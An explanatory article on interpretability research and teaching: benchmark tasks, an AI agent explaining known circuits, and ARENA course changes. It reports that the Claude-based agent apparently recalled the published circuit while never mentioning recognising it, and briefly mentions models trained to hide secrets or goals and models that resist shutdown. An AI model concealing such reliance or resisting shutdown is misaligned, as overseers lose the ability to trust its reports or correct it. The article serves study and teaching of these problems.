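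Researchers also need some tasks with known answers to test new methods, and it helps if everyone uses the same ones. *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, includes the name task and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two sets of multiple-choice questions because researchers had not. *MIB* warns that repeatedly studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", where methods improve on a few familiar cases but not in general.

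### When an AI agent already knows the circuit

The published name circuit is a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover anything, because language models can recite it. Haklay and colleagues encountered this problem with their agent for explaining known circuits. Two of its six test cases were the name circuits in GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model. The others covered acronyms, comparing numbers, the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box.

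The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example sentences and a list of the components in a circuit. For each component, it suggested three to five explanations, chose experiments to test them, and repeated this until it settled on one. On average, this took 4.5 rounds and about 14 experiments. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job. A second model, GPT-5, compared the explanations with the published ones.

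To see whether choosing experiments helped the agent, the researchers also gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked it to explain each component in a single step. Claude did about as well as the agent.

The agent did run sensible experiments. In the name task, it tried sentences such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to see whether a head responded only to sentences about giving. But the score depended only on the final explanation, so the agent got the same credit for a right answer whether it found it by experiment or recalled it from memory.

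Claude's memory of the published circuit would have been easy to overlook, because Claude never mentioned recognising the name task while working, usually avoided the original paper's terms and got some attention heads wrong. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the circuit, so it was not independent of the published answer either.

The test with scrambled results did not show how much Claude relied on memory. Its accuracy fell sharply only when scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. Below that level, Claude may have used memory to make up for the scrambled data, or the remaining data may still have been enough to show the real pattern.

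Even a model that has never seen a paper may be able to guess its findings. Without running any experiments, Claude proposed an algorithm for the box task that was similar to the published one. Researchers have explained only a few circuits in detail, and most contain familiar kinds of attention head, so a plausible guess has a good chance of being right.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's predictions. For each pair, the researchers swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately the weights that determine what they copy. They averaged the two effects to get a distance between the heads. A grouping scores close to 1 if heads are much closer to their own group than to any other, and below 0 if they tend to be closer to another group.

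| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, average | Single step, average | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Names, Pythia | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The published groups had the highest score, or tied for it, on every circuit in the table. But their best score was only 0.21, so heads with the same label often behave differently. For GPT-2 small's name circuit, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published one (rank correlation 0.74), but for the Pythia name circuit there was almost no relationship. The score depends only on how the heads are grouped, so an agent could group them correctly and still give the wrong explanation of what they do.

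A more direct solution is to test agents on models whose circuits no paper has described. Retraining GPT-2 small from a new random seed would probably make memorised head numbers useless, since the five Stanford models all rely on different heads. The agent could still guess that it should look for name movers, so a new task would be a better test of discovery.

### What newcomers work on now

Nanda's 2025 suggestions for first projects include none of the three tasks. Most involve larger models and behaviours that matter for safety:

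| Topic | What the learner does | What it practises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Reproduce the finding that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses a request, then try another model or concept | Patching and steering |
| Truth | Train probes on true and false statements in a newer model, then look for cases where they fail | Probing and building datasets |
| Hidden word | Find the secret word that researchers have trained a model to keep | Reading intermediate predictions, sparse autoencoders and prompting |
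| Written reasoning | Find out which sentences in a model's reasoning most affect its answer | Resampling text and working with modern models |

The methods overlap a lot with those of the older tasks. The hidden-word project also shares one of their main advantages. Although the model is realistic, the learner can check the answer because researchers planted the secret themselves. Researchers can also plant more worrying behaviour. In a contest Nanda cites, teams tried to discover a hidden goal in a specially trained model. Teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team using black-box methods, which don't examine a model's internals, came second. Nanda considers the result somewhat ambiguous.

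ARENA taught the name task in its interpretability week in January 2026 and kept it in June, when it added attribution graphs and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The interpretability week was the most popular part of the June course, but one participant asked ARENA to consider spending less time on mechanistic interpretability because priorities in the industry had changed.

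*New ARENA material*, the early 2026 announcement of these additions, also introduces a chapter on alignment science. Its exercises cover models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, models that resist shutdown, and AI agents that test other models for bad behaviour. One exercise asks students to work out why a steering experiment failed, a skill they rarely practise when replicating a polished result. The only prerequisite for all the new exercises is building a transformer, so learners can reach current research topics without doing any of the three older tasks.

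Modular addition and Othello, which the taught week leaves out, are still available for self-study. Kaieda's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (August 2026) lists twelve interpretability sets, including one on each of the three tasks. The introduction to ARENA's code repository describes all but the first two sets as optional, which would include the one on the name task. Kaieda warns that this description may be out of date, since the course website doesn't mark any set as required or optional. But modular addition was already optional when Balcells worked through it in 2024.

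ARENA still teaches the name task, although McDougall wanted exercises on active research topics. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, he says the aim is to show students what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like and to introduce the main ideas behind circuits. Neither purpose requires the circuit to be an open research question. University teachers seem to find the paper useful too. A University of Chicago course on language models assigned it for the second lecture in spring 2026, as part of the reading on attention.

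The three tasks can influence learners who never study them directly, as Kaieda's route shows. Kaieda started with a set on optimisation from the course's opening chapter, did the first two interpretability sets, moved on to how models store more features than they have neurons, and planned to do sparse autoencoders next. This route included none of the three tasks, but Kaieda's next planned article is about removing an attention head from GPT-2 and finding that the model still works. The same kind of self-repair surprised Wang and colleagues in the name task.
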